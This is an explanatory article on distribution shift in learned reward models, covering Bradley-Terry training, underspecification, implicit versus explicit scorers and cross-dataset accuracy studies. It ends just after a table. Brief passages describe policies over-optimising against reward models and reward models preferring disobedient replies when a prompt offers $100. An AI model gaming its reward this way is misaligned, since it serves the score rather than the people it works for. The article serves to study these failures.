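# Distribution shift in learned reward models: why a scorer trained on narrow data misjudges ordinary language

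## What a reward model learns from and what it is later asked to judge

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number meant to measure how good the reply is. Developers mainly use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training procedure that turns plain text predictors into chat assistants. People cannot grade every reply an assistant produces during training, so they compare a limited number of replies and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Its scores then replace human judgement, and the language model being trained, called the policy, changes step by step to earn higher scores. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several replies and to filter data for other models.

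Distribution shift is a difference between the text a model learned from and the text it later receives. Reward models are prone to it because they learn mostly from AI assistants' replies, which differ from the way people write to each other. Someone who has botched a task for a friend may type "sorry, my bad, I'll redo it tonight". A reward model scores that message just as it scores a page of polished advice, and the score doesn't show that the message was unfamiliar. The score's reliability depends on how the model was trained.

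### How a reward model is built

A reward model starts as a pretrained language model, which already encodes a great deal about how people use words. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes for each one a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the text up to that point. In a chatbot, a last layer converts the hidden state into probabilities for the next token. A reward model has a scoring layer instead. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) defines the score as the sum of the numbers in the hidden state at the end of the prompt and reply, each multiplied by a learned weight. In the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes much the same design and says it is the most common.

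Reward models are trained at very different scales. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a scoring layer on top of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open chat model with 72 billion parameters, trained in one pass over human comparisons because longer schedules gave worse results. *OR Else* (2026) describes a much smaller setup, in which a Llama model with about one billion parameters stays frozen and only a network on top of it, with about a million parameters, learns from 8,000 comparisons. The smaller setup makes it easy to see what each stage of training contributes. Pretraining may well have taught the language model what "my bad" means, but how far the phrase should raise or lower a score has to come from the preference data.

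### From pairs to scores

The training data consist of preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt and two replies, a "chosen" one that an annotator preferred and a "rejected" one. As Lambert points out, the chosen reply need not be a good answer, because it was only preferred to the other reply and both may be wrong.

Training needs a rule that connects two scores to one choice. Most open reward models take it from the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If reply A has the score a and reply B the score b, then

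P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The second form comes from dividing top and bottom by e^a. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's actual choice:

loss = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected)

If a chosen reply scores 2.0 and the rejected reply scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5, and the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.82. The loss is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. Equal scores give a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss. Each pair pushes its two scores apart with a strength equal to the probability the model still gives the rejected reply, which is 0.18 here and falls below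 0.02 once the gap between the scores reaches 4.

Adding 10 to both scores gives 12.0 and 10.5, but the difference is still 1.5, so the probability and the loss stay the same. The loss therefore doesn't determine where zero lies, and a score of 2.0 alone is no evidence that a reply is good. The added constant can even differ between prompts, because the two replies in a pair always share a prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, describes reward model training as logistic regression on score differences and warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility.

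In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The average score over the tokens the models share ranged from about −30 for one model to about +17 for another, so a score of zero would be far above average in the first and far below average in the second. Two versions of a single model from the developer Skywork, with the same base model and size, averaged about −30 and −9.

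Researchers therefore test reward models on pairs of replies. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, define accuracy as the share of unseen pairs in which the chosen reply gets the higher score, with a tie counting as half. A second measure, calibration, is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives the reply it scores higher a probability of 0.8 in each of 100 pairs, it should be right in about 80 of them. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that Anthropic's early reward models were very well calibrated when trained on helpfulness data alone, and slightly under-confident when the data also covered harmlessness. They vouched for this calibration only on text similar to the training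 set.

Some reward models have no scoring layer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to train a language model directly on preference pairs, so that a reply can be scored from the model's own word probabilities. The score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the reply's probability under the trained model and its probability under a reference model, normally the one from which training started. Razin and colleagues call a model used this way an implicit reward model, and one with a scoring layer an explicit reward model. Both kinds can learn from the same pairs with the same loss, but Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* that implicit ones tend to lose more accuracy on unfamiliar text.

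### What the pairs contain

A reward model learns its scores from comparisons, so it matters which replies people compared. Bai and colleagues hired crowdworkers, most of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to hold conversations with language models. At each turn the worker read two replies and picked the more helpful one or, in a separate task meant to expose bad behaviour, the more harmful one. Models wrote all the replies used in training. Roughly 20 workers supplied about 80% of the data.

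Not all preference datasets rely on a narrow pool of annotators. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) drew on more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions for a corpus of 40,476 samples, about a fifth of them in languages other than English. The prompts came from logs of real people's chats with assistants, but the replies came from 17 language models. The team removed material containing profanity, harmful content, stereotypes or personal information. It also dropped samples on which the annotators disagreed widely, reasoning that the tasks were too subjective or that someone had missed something. Each filter is sensible by itself, but together they are likely to thin out coarse language and questions of taste, and much everyday speech involves one or the other.

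*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger collection of 40 million pairs, drawn from more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of the pairs contain a prompt or reply written by a language model, and over 95% are in English. Information seeking makes up 40.4% of the tasks and coding 32.7%. Role playing, the category in which a model might most plausibly speak as an ordinary person, accounts for 0.37%, which would still be some 150,000 pairs. Fewer than 20 trained annotators did the human labelling, and language models guided by their labels did the rest.

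Using a broader set of raters does not by itself make the replies they rate more varied. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied PRISM, a corpus in which about 1,400 people rated replies from 21 models. The reward models they trained on it became sensitive to traces of which model had written a reply, because the raters liked some models better than others. These traces are a shortcut feature, a surface trait that predicts preference in the training data without causing it. Because they are traits of assistants, it is unclear what they should predict about a text message from a colleague.

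Some corpora consist of human writing. Wang and colleagues mention two older ones, built from online forums and from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained a reward model on about 400,000 Reddit comments. These collections are specialised, however. The data that leading companies use is largely unknown, so any description of a "typical" corpus is based on the public ones. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

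The ordinary corpora also contain casual language, since people who type to a chatbot use slang, skip capitals and say sorry. But this language is in the prompt, and the reward model scores the reply. It can therefore process many casual messages in training and still get little or no signal about when a casual reply is better than a formal one.

### Shifts in the prompt, in the reply and in the policy

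That asymmetry is a reason to distinguish two kinds of distribution shift. Prompt shift is a change in the user's request. For example, a reward model trained on questions about code and general knowledge might score a standard assistant reply to a question in a regional dialect. Response shift is a change in the reply being scored, such as a four-word text message answering a routine request. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, varied the two separately and then together. Scoring private chat logs with a reward model involves both shifts at once.

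Every new text differs from the training data somehow, so researchers call a text out-of-distribution only when it differs in a way that matters to the model's output. An apology for a late report, for example, has a familiar topic but may be written in an unfamiliar register.

The policy causes a further shift as it trains, because its replies change to earn higher scores and eventually stop resembling the replies that annotators compared. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) noted that a reward model ought to be accurate even in situations that the learning system has never visited, whereas machine learning models usually give meaningful predictions only on inputs like their training data. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, warns that a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly unless it also learns from the policy's newest outputs. Meta therefore gathered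 new comparisons before each round of tuning, and Bai and colleagues updated their models roughly every week. Without such updates, the policy may drift towards replies that the reward model scores too highly, which is known as over-optimisation.

New comparisons of the latest assistant's replies address the shift that the policy causes. They do little to help the reward model judge ordinary writing, such as an apology to a friend, because they only add more assistant prose to the training data, perhaps from a single family of models.

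### A false positive and a misranking

People who say a model "gets apologies wrong" may mean either of two errors, and evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

A detector classifies a text as having or lacking some property, such as being toxic or being a refusal. It computes a score and flags the text if the score is above a threshold. A false positive is a flagged text that lacks the property. Suppose a refusal detector was trained on assistants' refusals, many of which begin with "sorry". It gives "sorry, my bad, I'll redo it tonight" a refusal score of 0.7, and the threshold is 0.5, so it flags the message as a refusal, although the writer has just agreed to do the work. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would remove this error, but the detector would then miss some real refusals.

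A preference scorer has no threshold that separates good replies from bad ones; only the differences between scores matter. Suppose the prompt is a colleague's complaint that a set of slides shows last year's figures. One reply is "sorry, my bad, I'll redo it tonight". The other is a courteous paragraph about the importance of accurate data that promises nothing. Most people would rather have the first, but the reward model gives it 0.5 and the paragraph 2.0, which implies a probability of only 0.18 that people prefer the apology. This is a misranking, because the worse reply has the higher score, and adding a constant to both scores would not fix it. If the apology had scored −3 and the paragraph −5, the ranking would have been right even though both scores are negative.

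The two errors occur together when someone sets a cut-off on a reward model's scores, for instance to discard every reply below zero. This uses the reward model as a detector, with a threshold on a scale whose zero is arbitrary. Scott and Roberts built a model that also combines the two roles, but they trained it on yes-or-no labels for whether a comment had earned at least 40% of the score of the comment it answered. Its output is the probability of a yes, so a single output is meaningful on its own, even though it later serves as a reward in training.

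Bai and colleagues describe two human-written replies to a question about how US presidential elections work. One apologised for not knowing the answer and suggested Google, while the other gave a confident account with subtle errors. The reward models scored the inaccurate reply much higher. Bai and colleagues thought this might be because the models had trained only on machine-written replies. The mistake could also have arisen without distribution shift. The crowdworkers did little fact-checking and often favoured replies with broken web links, so a reward model could have learned from their choices to score a full answer above an honest "I don't know".

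## Why the training pairs do not fix scores on unfamiliar language

Each preference pair constrains only the difference between two scores. Reward models that give the same differences on every training pair can therefore rank a new kind of reply in opposite ways. An artificial reward model with two features is enough to show this.

### Three reward models that fit the same pairs

Suppose that "correct" is 1 if a reply answers the question correctly and 0 otherwise, and that "apologises" is 1 if the reply contains an apology and 0 otherwise. The score is

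score = w₁ × correct + w₂ × apologises

and training has to find the weights w₁ and w₂. In every training pair the chosen reply is correct and doesn't apologise, while the rejected reply apologises and isn't correct. This exaggerates a pattern that is plausible in assistant data, where "I'm sorry" often introduces a failure to answer.

The chosen reply scores w₁ and the rejected reply scores w₂, so the margin is w₁ − w₂. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so suppose training stops at a margin of 3, where the Bradley-Terry formula gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.95. Many combinations of w₁ and w₂ give this margin. The table shows three of them, and the probability that each model prefers a correct reply with an apology to a reply with neither feature.

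| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Margin on training pairs | Probability of the annotator's choice | Margin on the new pair | Probability that the correct apology wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 0.95 | 3 | 0.95 |
| (1.5, −1.5) | 3 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.50 |
| (0, −3) | 3 | 0.95 | −3 | 0.05 |

The model with weights (3, 0) scores replies only on correctness. The model with weights (0, −3) only penalises apologies, yet its training loss is exactly the same. If the meeting is at four, this second model scores the reply "sorry, my bad, the meeting is at four" below an irrelevant reply that doesn't apologise.

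A million more pairs of the same kind would not separate these models, because the margins of those pairs depend only on w₁ − w₂, while the new pair's margin depends on w₁ + w₂. A pair in which both replies are correct and only one apologises would help, because its margin is w₂ alone. If annotators chose each reply equally often, training would pull w₂ towards zero, and only (3, 0) of the three models would fit.

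Without such pairs, the result depends on where training starts. Each training step adds some amount to w₁ and subtracts the same amount from w₂, so their sum never changes. Training that starts from (0, 0) ends at (1.5, −1.5), from (1.5, 1.5) it ends at (3, 0), and from (−1.5, −1.5) it ends at (0, −3). The score of the correct apology is w₁ + w₂, so training doesn't change it in any of the three cases.

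### From two features to real preference data

Researchers call this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it gives reliable results on unseen data of the familiar kind but variable results on other data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses a related ambiguity that remains even with infinite data. It groups together reward functions that would produce identical data. A learning procedure may end at any member of the group that contains the true reward function, which does no harm if all the members lead to the same result in the intended use. The arbitrary constant in a Bradley-Terry score is harmless because it never changes which of two replies to a prompt ranks higher. The choice between (3, 0) and (0, −3) is harmless only until the model has to score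 a correct apology.

For pairwise comparisons specifically, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved both a guarantee and its limit. If the true preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a model that minimises the loss on unlimited data recovers the right probabilities for the kinds of comparison that occur in the data. The guarantee doesn't extend to other comparisons. To measure how well a training set covers a given test set, they define a quantity called connectivity:

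connectivity = the smallest value, over all pairs of scorers f and g, of E_train[(Δf − Δg)²] / Var_test[f − g]

Here Δf is the margin scorer f gives a training pair. The numerator is the average squared difference between the two scorers' margins in training, and the denominator is the variance of the difference between their scores on test replies. Low connectivity means that two scorers can give similar margins in training but very different scores on test replies. In the example, the weights (3, 0) and (0, −3) give identical training margins, so the numerator is 0. Their scores differ by 6 on the correct apology and by 0 on the reply with neither feature. If the two replies are equally common, the variance is 9 and the connectivity is 0. Pukdee and colleagues' upper bound on the error contains the factor 1/connectivity, so here it places no limit on the error.

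They also calculated connectivity for real data. They trained scoring layers on a frozen Llama model, using 10,000 pairs from each of four corpora, and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a general collection of instructions and replies. The layer trained on UltraFeedback was 82% accurate. SHP, a corpus of Reddit comments, had the highest connectivity to the test set, and its layer was 78% accurate. Two corpora with many safety comparisons had much lower connectivity. The one with the lowest gave 75% and the other 74%, so connectivity is only a rough guide to accuracy. The test labels also came from another reward model, so accuracy here means agreement with that model. Still, training on Reddit comments produced a better scorer of assistant replies than training on the safety data did. They didn't test the other direction, from assistant replies to comments, which would matter more for judging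 ordinary language.

### The generalisation gap

A measure of the resulting damage has to compare the same reward model on two sources of replies. *From Approximation to Emergence* defines a reward-model generalisation gap as the mismatch between two average losses:

E_π_train[loss(r)] versus E_π_θ[loss(r)]

Here r is the reward model, π_train is the source of the replies that annotators compared, and π_θ is the policy after optimisation. The definition was written for the shift that a policy causes, but a collection of human messages can replace π_θ.

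In the two-feature example, all three models have a training loss of 0.05. If people prefer the correct apology in the new comparison, the loss on that comparison is 0.05 for (3, 0), 0.69 for (1.5, −1.5) and 3.05 for (0, −3). These losses exceed the training loss by 0, 0.64 and 3.00, respectively. No one could have predicted which model would have which gap from the training loss or from accuracy on held-out pairs similar to the training pairs.

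Calculating the second average takes new human judgements, because the loss depends on which reply people prefer, and those preferences may follow a different rule in the new setting. Someone who wants a full explanation from an assistant may want four words from a friend. In that case, even a model that learned the training preferences perfectly would misrank the friend's reply. The monograph states more generally that, without some assumption about how the old and new data are related, a predictor can be perfect on the old data and arbitrary on the new.

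### What pretraining contributes

When the training pairs do not determine a score, much of it depends on the pretrained language model from which the reward model was built. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes an early demonstration with BERT, a language model of 340 million parameters. The researchers took five copies that differed only in the random seed used for pretraining, which sets such things as the starting weights and the order of the data. They then trained each copy further 20 times with different seeds. The resulting models differed substantially in how much they relied on particular shortcuts, such as stereotypes.

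Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to reward models in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five versions of T5, an older Google language model, at each of three sizes up to 3 billion parameters. They then trained each version five times on each task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. On familiar data, these models had almost the same accuracy. For the helpfulness task, the largest models averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

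The differences appeared when the reward models were used to choose among a policy's outputs. Given the same 16 candidates, two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different winners more than half the time, on both summaries and assistant replies and at every size. Each model's winners got higher scores from reward models that shared its pretraining seed than from those that didn't. Reinforcement learning made the rankings diverge further. These models are small by current standards, but the gap between shared and different pretraining persisted at larger sizes.

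Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared model families instead of seeds in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They trained reward models from a Llama model and a Gemma model on the same preference data with the same settings, then ranked single words as answers to the earlier question about the greatest thing ever. The Llama version ranked words about individual achievement higher, while the Gemma version favoured words about relationships. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed early in training but stopped closing about a third of the way through. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to largely remove the difference between these two, and that many pairs did not close the gap between either of them and a model based on Qwen. One-word answers are very different from the long replies in most preference data, so pretraining would be expected to still affect their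 scores.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models give slightly higher scores to text written by their own base model, even after accounting for the preference data. The choice of base model may therefore affect how a reward model scores a phrase like "my bad".

Underspecification is more severe in some settings than in others. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for distribution shift, supplies training data from several domains and a separate unfamiliar set for selecting models. On most of its datasets, results varied across repeated training runs about as much on familiar data (a standard deviation of 2.0 points) as on unfamiliar data (2.6 points). These averages exclude the two exceptions, online comments and Amazon reviews, which both consist of ordinary writing. *WILDS* attributes their larger variation to smaller test groups. The tests involve classifiers and other predictors,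 not reward models, but they suggest that varied training data can reduce underspecification. In the apology example, the training data could include one source in which apologies accompany good answers and another in which they accompany bad ones.

### What several models can reveal together

One precaution is to train several reward models and treat a reply with suspicion if their scores for it differ widely. In the two-feature example, this works well if the models happen to have the weights (3, 0), (1.5, −1.5) and (0, −3). Their probabilities for the correct apology are then 0.95, 0.50 and 0.05. This spread shows that the training pairs did not determine which answer to prefer, but it doesn't show which answer is right.

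However, if all the models start from (−1.5, −1.5), they all end at (0, −3) and give the apology a probability of 0.05. The scores agree because the models share a starting point, so the agreement is not evidence that people would dislike the reply.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models helped in practice, but only to a limited extent. They combined five reward models, most simply by averaging their scores, after adding a term to the loss that kept the arbitrary constants in those scores comparable. On a summarisation task, a larger reward model scored the output chosen by a single 3-billion-parameter model above the starting policy's on 85.3% of prompts. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared pretraining and 90% for one whose members were pretrained with different seeds. The larger model was trained on the same preference data, so it may have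 shared some of the smaller models' errors.

The ensembles did not prevent mistakes that their members shared. On the helpfulness task, about 8% of both the chosen and the rejected replies were lists, so the format barely predicted preference. Yet after reinforcement learning, about half the policy's replies were lists, both when it was trained against the ensemble and when it was trained against any one of three of the five members alone. Eisenstein and colleagues point to earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between two answers but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Reward models trained on assistant prose could likewise agree on a low score for slang.

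### Why implicit reward models depend more on exact words

The form of the reward model also affects how it extends what it learned to new wording. Razin and colleagues compared explicit and implicit reward models built from the same language models, data and loss. In symbols, the two scores for a reply y to a prompt x are

explicit: r(x, y) = ⟨u, h(x, y)⟩

implicit: r(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

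where h is the final hidden state, u the learned weights, π and π_ref the probabilities under the trained and reference models, and β the constant. The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

To find out how a lesson spreads, Razin and colleagues calculated how one training step on a pair changes the score of some other reply. They assumed that the hidden states stay fixed. For an explicit model the change is

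change = η × g × ⟨h_new, h_chosen − h_rejected⟩

where η is the size of the step and g is the probability that the model still gives to the rejected reply. The new reply's score rises if its hidden state is more closely aligned with that of the chosen reply than with that of the rejected one. Its exact words have no further effect. Pretrained models tend to give similar hidden states to texts with similar meanings, so a lesson about "I apologise for the error" can carry over to "my bad".

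A reward model's ability to match phrasings that mean the same thing is useful only if it learned to score the original phrasing correctly. A model that learned to penalise formal apologies may also penalise casual ones because it represents both as having the same meaning.

An implicit model works with the probabilities of individual tokens, which have to add up to one. Suppose a colleague points out an error and the only possible replies are four single tokens. The reference model gives "Sorry" and "Whatever" a probability of 0.3 each, and "Apologies" and "Nope" 0.2 each. Annotators preferred "Sorry" to "Whatever". Suppose training doubles the weight of "Sorry", halves that of "Whatever" and leaves the other two alone. The weights are now 0.6, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.2, and dividing by their total of 1.15 turns them back into probabilities. With β = 1, the scores are

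- Sorry: ln(0.52 / 0.3) = 0.55
- Whatever: ln(0.13 / 0.3) = −0.83
- Apologies: ln(0.174 / 0.2) = −0.14
- Nope: ln(0.174 / 0.2) = −0.14

"Apologies" now scores lower than before and ties with "Nope", although it means the same as the preferred reply. Razin and colleagues proved that this happens generally under three simplified conditions: hidden states are fixed, all training replies are one token long, and both kinds of model can fit the training data. Under these conditions, an implicit model has an accuracy of exactly 0.5 on pairs of tokens that were absent from training. An explicit model can rank such pairs correctly if the hidden states consistently separate good replies from bad ones.

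For longer replies, the change in an implicit score is a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the new reply and one from a training reply. Pairs of matching tokens move the score in the right direction, but pairs of different tokens can move it in the wrong direction, especially when each token would have been likely in the other's place, as synonyms often are. An implicit model can therefore do worse than chance on a paraphrase.

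In a small experiment, researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models on prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They wrote four replies that agreed, which were always the chosen ones, and four that disagreed. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these replies perfectly. On paraphrases of the same replies, the explicit models had an accuracy of 1, while the implicit models had an accuracy of about 0.02, ranking nearly every pair backwards.

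In a larger experiment, Razin and colleagues trained all the weights of six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, so the assumption of fixed hidden states no longer applied. They distinguished changes of wording, such as paraphrase or translation, from changes of subject, such as a move from general chat to mathematics or code. The table gives the average accuracies.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
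|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind of data | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| General chat | Changed wording | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| General chat | Changed subject | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| Mathematics | Same kind of data | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Mathematics | Changed wording | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Mathematics | Changed subject | 0.505 | 0.517 |

The mathematics results fit the theory closely, since the implicit models' accuracy fell almost to chance when the wording changed and the explicit models' accuracy did not. The chat results fit less well. Explicit models were more accurate on reworded replies, but they had lost more accuracy than the implicit models, which started lower. Razin and colleagues attribute the low start to the ordinary test replies, which already express familiar kinds of content in new words. When the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code, the implicit models did better, and the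 theory doesn't explain why. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, an implicit model ranked below several explicit ones, although the models were trained differently.

An implicit model can learn to recognise correct replies without learning to write them. This counts against a rival explanation for the gap, which is that an implicit model is also a text generator and so must first learn to write good replies, often a harder task than recognising them. Razin and colleagues tested this explanation with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is believed to be hard. Their implicit models distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with an accuracy of 0.993, against 0.980 for explicit models, without generating a single valid route. They could do this because the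 score depends on a ratio of probabilities. If a correct reply's probability rises from one in a billion to two in a billion, its score rises by β ln 2, though the model will still almost never write it.

### Which shortcut a given model has learned

This theory does not identify the shortcut in a particular reward model. The two-feature example shows that a model could penalise apologies without any sign of it in the training loss, but the weights (3, 0) are just as possible as (0, −3). A real model's features are also unlabelled directions in a hidden state with thousands of entries, and an apology may share a direction with refusal, low confidence or politeness.

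Preference data can suggest how a reward model will score unfamiliar language, but it can't establish it. If rejected replies in the corpus often apologise, a penalty for apologies is plausible. However, the policies that Eisenstein and colleagues trained started using lists even though lists were equally common among chosen and rejected replies. Two models trained on the same corpus may also differ because of their pretraining. Finding out how apologies affect a given reward model's scores requires scoring correct replies with and without an apology.

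## Experiments that shift the prompts or the responses

A reward model that does well on held-out pairs from its own dataset usually does worse on pairs from other sources. The size of the drop depends only partly on how different the new text looks. Changing the language or subject may lower accuracy by a few points or hardly at all, while a small change in the request can push the same model's accuracy below chance.

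### Changing one side at a time

LeVine and colleagues tested a small open reward model, OpenAssistant's DeBERTa-v3-large, on English summaries like those in its training set. Each prompt is a text, and the two replies are summaries of it. They machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, German and Spanish, and kept the original human choices as the right answers. The table gives averages over the three languages. To calculate the calibration error, they sorted the predictions into ten bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to bins with more predictions.

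| Prompts | Replies | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5 points |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8 points |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0 points |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8 points |

Translating the responses lowered accuracy by 6.6 points, and translating the prompts lowered it by 2.0. Some of the larger drop may come from the translator, which can blur the differences that made people prefer one summary over another.

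To vary the size of the shift, they also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. When they altered a few words in the replies, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. As the replies approached nonsense, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on intact text. Good calibration is easy to achieve on nonsense, because neither reply is better and a probability near 0.5 is correct. The translated replies behaved like text with about 15% of its words altered, which is in the overconfident range. The experiment didn't include casual English, which may well fall in that range too because it is unfamiliar without being gibberish.

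Even completely random prompts reduced accuracy less than LeVine and colleagues expected. The model seems to have scored the summaries largely without using the text they summarised. Such a model would have trouble scoring a short apology to a colleague who complains about last year's figures, because only the prompt shows that the apology is a suitable reply.

Lin and colleagues tested the two shifts separately on newer models with about two billion parameters. For prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, with the same annotators judging both. For response shift, they kept the UltraFeedback prompts but had two Llama 3 models write new responses, which GPT-4 compared. Implicit reward models did worse than explicit ones under both shifts.

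### From one preference dataset to another

In their main experiment, Lin and colleagues changed prompts and replies together. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, using UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena (people's votes between two chatbots) or HH-RLHF (the conversations that Bai and colleagues collected). They tested each reward model on its own dataset and five others. Averaged over the nine combinations of language model and training set, both kinds were about 77% accurate on their own datasets. On the others, the explicit models averaged 66.3% and the implicit ones 63.5%.

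Lin and colleagues report that implicit models did worse than explicit ones on shifted data, by 3% on average and 7% at most. The shift itself caused a much larger loss, about 10 points for explicit models and 13 for implicit ones.

Even that loss is partly due to some datasets being harder to predict than others. The smallest explicit model trained on UltraFeedback was 77.7% accurate on that dataset and 58.0% accurate on HH-RLHF. But the same model trained on HH-RLHF was only 70.4% accurate there. About 12 of the 20 lost points therefore come from training on a different dataset, and the rest from a harder test.

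In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models with 8 billion parameters on each of six datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. A model trained on one dataset's own labels and tested on another in the same category was on average 5.2 points less accurate than a model trained on the second dataset. By their accuracy figures, the gap averaged 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness.

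A shift between datasets does not always lower accuracy. In one case, on the harmlessness dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, models trained on RAIL, a different harmlessness dataset, were 96.5% and 95.3% accurate, compared with 89.3% and 88.1% for models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself.

Le and colleagues were mainly interested in weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. This is a small-scale stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The weak teachers had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and learned from the datasets' own labels, then labelled new pairs for the 8-billion-parameter students. A student's advantage over its teacher could shrink on unfamiliar data. The Llama student trained on UltraFeedback, for instance, was 1.7 points more accurate than its teacher on that dataset but only 0.6 points more accurate on Anthropic's helpfulness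 data.

They suspected that training on one dataset pulls the student's hidden states away from the general features it acquired in pretraining. Their remedy, called ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the original model and adds a penalty for moving away from it:

loss = preference loss + λ × average squared distance between the student's and the frozen copy's hidden states

The average covers only the reply tokens at the last layer, and λ is 0.0001. Stronger penalties gave worse results because they constrained the student too much for it to learn the preferences.

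On unfamiliar datasets, ordinary weak-to-strong students were 6.4 points less accurate than strong models trained on the test dataset, and ANCHOR reduced this gap to 5.5 points. Changing datasets accounts for 5.2 points of each figure. ANCHOR therefore cut the extra accuracy loss from weak labels from 1.15 to 0.23 points but didn't reduce the larger loss from changing datasets. It also failed in some cases, such as a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 that was still 2.6 points less accurate than its own teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness data. Other penalty strengths and layers didn't fix this. Keeping pretrained features intact doesn't give a model information about what a different group of annotators values.

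The datasets differ in several ways, and the experiment doesn't show which difference matters most. The preferred replies average 56 tokens in Anthropic's helpfulness data and 389 in HelpSteer3. The labels also come from different procedures, including single human choices, graded human ratings and scores from GPT-4. Le and colleagues call this a compound shift and don't claim to have separated its parts.

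A simple classifier may be enough to predict how badly a model will transfer between two datasets. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) describes training one to tell which of two conversation datasets a text came from. The classifier was 63% accurate for the pair with the smallest transfer gap. It was at least 95% accurate for pairs that included HH-RLHF, and those pairs had some of the largest gaps. The models tested for transfer predict what users type, so this result doesn't show whether the relation holds for reward models. It might not always hold, because two datasets can look completely different and still reward the same shortcut.

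### Why a new subject can be harmless

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, created 69 distribution shifts and tested reward models built from LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta. In the extreme shifts, the subject, difficulty, language or setting changes a great deal. The models often handled these well. For example, one that had learned to judge only answers to Python programming problems was 84% accurate on questions about US history.

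The other shifts test for particular mistakes, and reward models did much worse on them. When the instruction asked for a wrong answer to a science question, the model trained on Python was 42% accurate, so it preferred the right answer more often than not. A model trained on US history was 12% accurate on a set that called for unhelpful replies, although a model tuned on that set reached 100%. Reward models also preferred disobedient replies when the prompt offered the responder $100 to disobey.

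The two-feature model from the previous section explains why these results don't track distance from the training data. History is further from Python than a request for a wrong answer is from an ordinary question. Let the features be "follows the instruction" and "sounds like a good answer", with weights w₁ and w₂. In ordinary training pairs, the chosen reply has both features and the rejected reply has neither, so the margin is w₁ + w₂. A pair about history follows the same pattern and has the same margin. If the instruction asks for a wrong answer, however, the chosen reply has only the first feature and the rejected reply has only the second, so the margin is w₁ − w₂.

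| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Margin on Python | Margin on history | Margin when the prompt asks for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| (0, 3) | 3 | 3 | −3 |

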